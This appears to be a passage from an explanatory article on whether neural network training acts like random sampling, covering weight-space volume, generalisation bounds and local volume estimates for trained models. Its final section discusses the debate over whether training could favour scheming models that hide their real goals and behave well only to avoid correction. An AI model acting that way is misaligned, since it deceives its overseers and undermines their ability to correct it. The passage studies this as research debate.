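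The random walk may also miss isolated solutions. Almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, and a walk that flips a few weights at a time would have trouble finding them. If binary networks with several layers also have many isolated solutions, the walk could cover all the test accuracies evenly and still undercount those solutions. Isolated solutions tend to predict worse in the teacher version of the perceptron, so undercounting them would probably make the estimated test accuracy of random sampling too high. Four independent runs of one configuration gave similar curves, but all four could have missed the same solutions.

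### Training without batch noise

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, full-batch descent, which has no batch noise, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations and trailed by 1.4 and 0.2 points in the other two. So batch noise can't explain SGD's advantage over random sampling here. The advantage must come from something the two training methods share, such as following the gradient from a random start.

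This conclusion is about training with the Adam optimiser and BinaryConnect, which both methods used. BinaryConnect trains continuous weights behind the binary ones. SGD's results also varied between runs, with a spread of 8 points for the base network on 300 MNIST images.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues found similar evidence in ordinary networks. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), they argued that training doesn't need random batches to generalise well. As Peleg and Hein describe the result, gradient descent with explicit regularisation can perform comparably to SGD. The regularisation is an important qualification, because if a penalty must make up for the missing noise, the noise may well be useful in ordinary training. The label-noise experiments of HaoChen and colleagues also suggest this, since the type of noise changed accuracy by more than ten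 points. But a method with no temperature can evidently reach good solutions, so good generalisation is poor evidence that training samples from a Gibbs distribution.

### Why a random fit can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that Guess and Check generalises if some small network, the teacher, produces the labels. Let p be the probability that one random guess computes the same function as the teacher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network that Guess and Check returns has a test error below ε if the number of examples n exceeds

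[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The proof uses the fact that a guess that matches the teacher always fits the data, so the algorithm usually stops within about 1/p guesses. The guesses don't depend on the data, so it is as if the algorithm were choosing from a fixed list of about 1/p functions. A function with error rate ε or more fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that the list contains such a function that fits all n examples is then at most about e^(−εn)/p, which is small once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

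The next step is to use volume to show that p isn't too small. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability, and a unit with zero input gives zero output. A wide network with one hidden layer matches a narrow teacher if a few of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and the others have zero outgoing weights. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value. Simple functions leave more weights free, so they fill more of weight space, even though every weight setting is equally likely under the prior.

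For example, take a teacher with 784 inputs and 10 hidden units, a student with 1,000 hidden units, and Q = 256. Matching the teacher fixes 8,851 of the student's 786,001 weights and biases, so ln(1/p) is at most about 49,000. For a test error below 10 per cent, the bound requires roughly 490,000 examples. That is far fewer than the 44 million required if all the student's weights are counted, but still about eight times the size of the MNIST training set. The theorem explains how a random fit can generalise in a network with many surplus weights, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of practical networks or show whether SGD resembles a random fit.

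Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. The model is a product of weight matrices, and the task is to recover a whole matrix from partial measurements. They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the weight matrices become wider and better as their number grows.

The simplest version, in which some entries of the matrix are missing, shows why. When the factors are very wide, each entry of a random product is a sum of many small terms, so the entries are close to independent Gaussian variables. The known entries then contain almost no information about the missing ones, and a random fit fills them in arbitrarily. When many random matrices are multiplied, each factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until one direction dominates. The product then has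 nearly rank one, meaning that its rows are almost multiples of each other. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second begins with 3, the missing entry must be close to 6. A random fit is therefore close to correct whenever the true matrix also has rank one.

The harm from width is consistent with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. Their bound rises by ln Q for every hidden unit added to the student, so for a fixed training set it eventually becomes too large to guarantee anything. The benefit from depth agrees with the spiral experiment, but Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts, and Pakman and colleagues got mixed results. There may be no general rule about depth, because a simplicity bias helps only if the task is simple in the way that the architecture favours.

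### Estimating the volume around one network

Language models are far too large for Guess and Check or a Wang-Landau count. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, instead estimates the volume around a single trained network. This region contains all weights reachable from the trained ones in a straight line without the model's behaviour changing by more than a set amount. They measure the change as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats.

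Let r(u) be the distance one can go in direction u before reaching the limit. In d dimensions, the local volume is

V = (S/d) · average of r(u)^d over all directions u,

where S is the surface area of the unit sphere. One can find r(u) for a random direction by trying different distances. Some directions never change the behaviour, which would make V infinite, so Scherlis and Belrose weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network. V then becomes the probability that a random initialisation lands in the region.

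A plain average over random directions is correct in principle but fails in practice, because a few extremely rare directions contribute almost all of the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 0.1. The distance from the centre to the boundary in a typical random direction is r ≈ 0.14, but a ball of the same volume has a radius of about 0.32. The typical estimate of the volume is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^352. The flatness radius of Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness.

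Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They can find these directions from the averages of squared gradients that Adam stores during training. It is easy to check whether this improves the estimate, because the larger of two such estimates is almost always the better one. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume a thousandfold with probability at most one in a thousand.

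For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. The excess may come partly from trained weights that are very unlikely under the initial Gaussian, and partly from an estimate of the volume that is still too low. They say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are.

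Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute figures. In one experiment, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights was trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and another was trained with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second was less accurate on new images and ended with a smaller local volume. Like the random-label experiments, this links volume to generalisation but compares minima of two different losses, so it doesn't test whether SGD selects minima by their volume.

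Scherlis and Belrose themselves doubt the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. Besides the long mixing time, they note that weights descending into a quadratic basin bunch together much faster in steep directions than a Gibbs distribution would allow. They prefer a version in which volume determines the probability of each basin but not the distribution inside it. *Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, proposes a different correction, in which the local steady state of SGD, if one exists, is a Bayesian posterior at a changed temperature that also depends on how accessible each region is. As future work, Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing the basin version directly by measuring how much of the initial distribution leads to each final behaviour.

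### Volume and hidden goals

Volume arguments also appear in a dispute over whether training would favour AI models that hide their real goals and behave well only to avoid correction. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that many more goals would give a model a reason to pretend than would make it behave well sincerely, so training may be more likely to produce a model that pretends. He gives some weight to a loose form of this argument but stresses that nobody knows how to do the counting properly. Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise, because functions that fit the training data but fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues illustrate this point, since nearly all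 of the 2^100 possible functions generalise poorly and training almost never finds them. Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count weight settings rather than functions or goals, in which case the success of ordinary networks is no objection. The argument would then need evidence that models with hidden goals fill more of the low-loss weight space than sincere ones, and that training favours larger volumes strongly enough for this to matter. Neither side has such measurements, although Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming.
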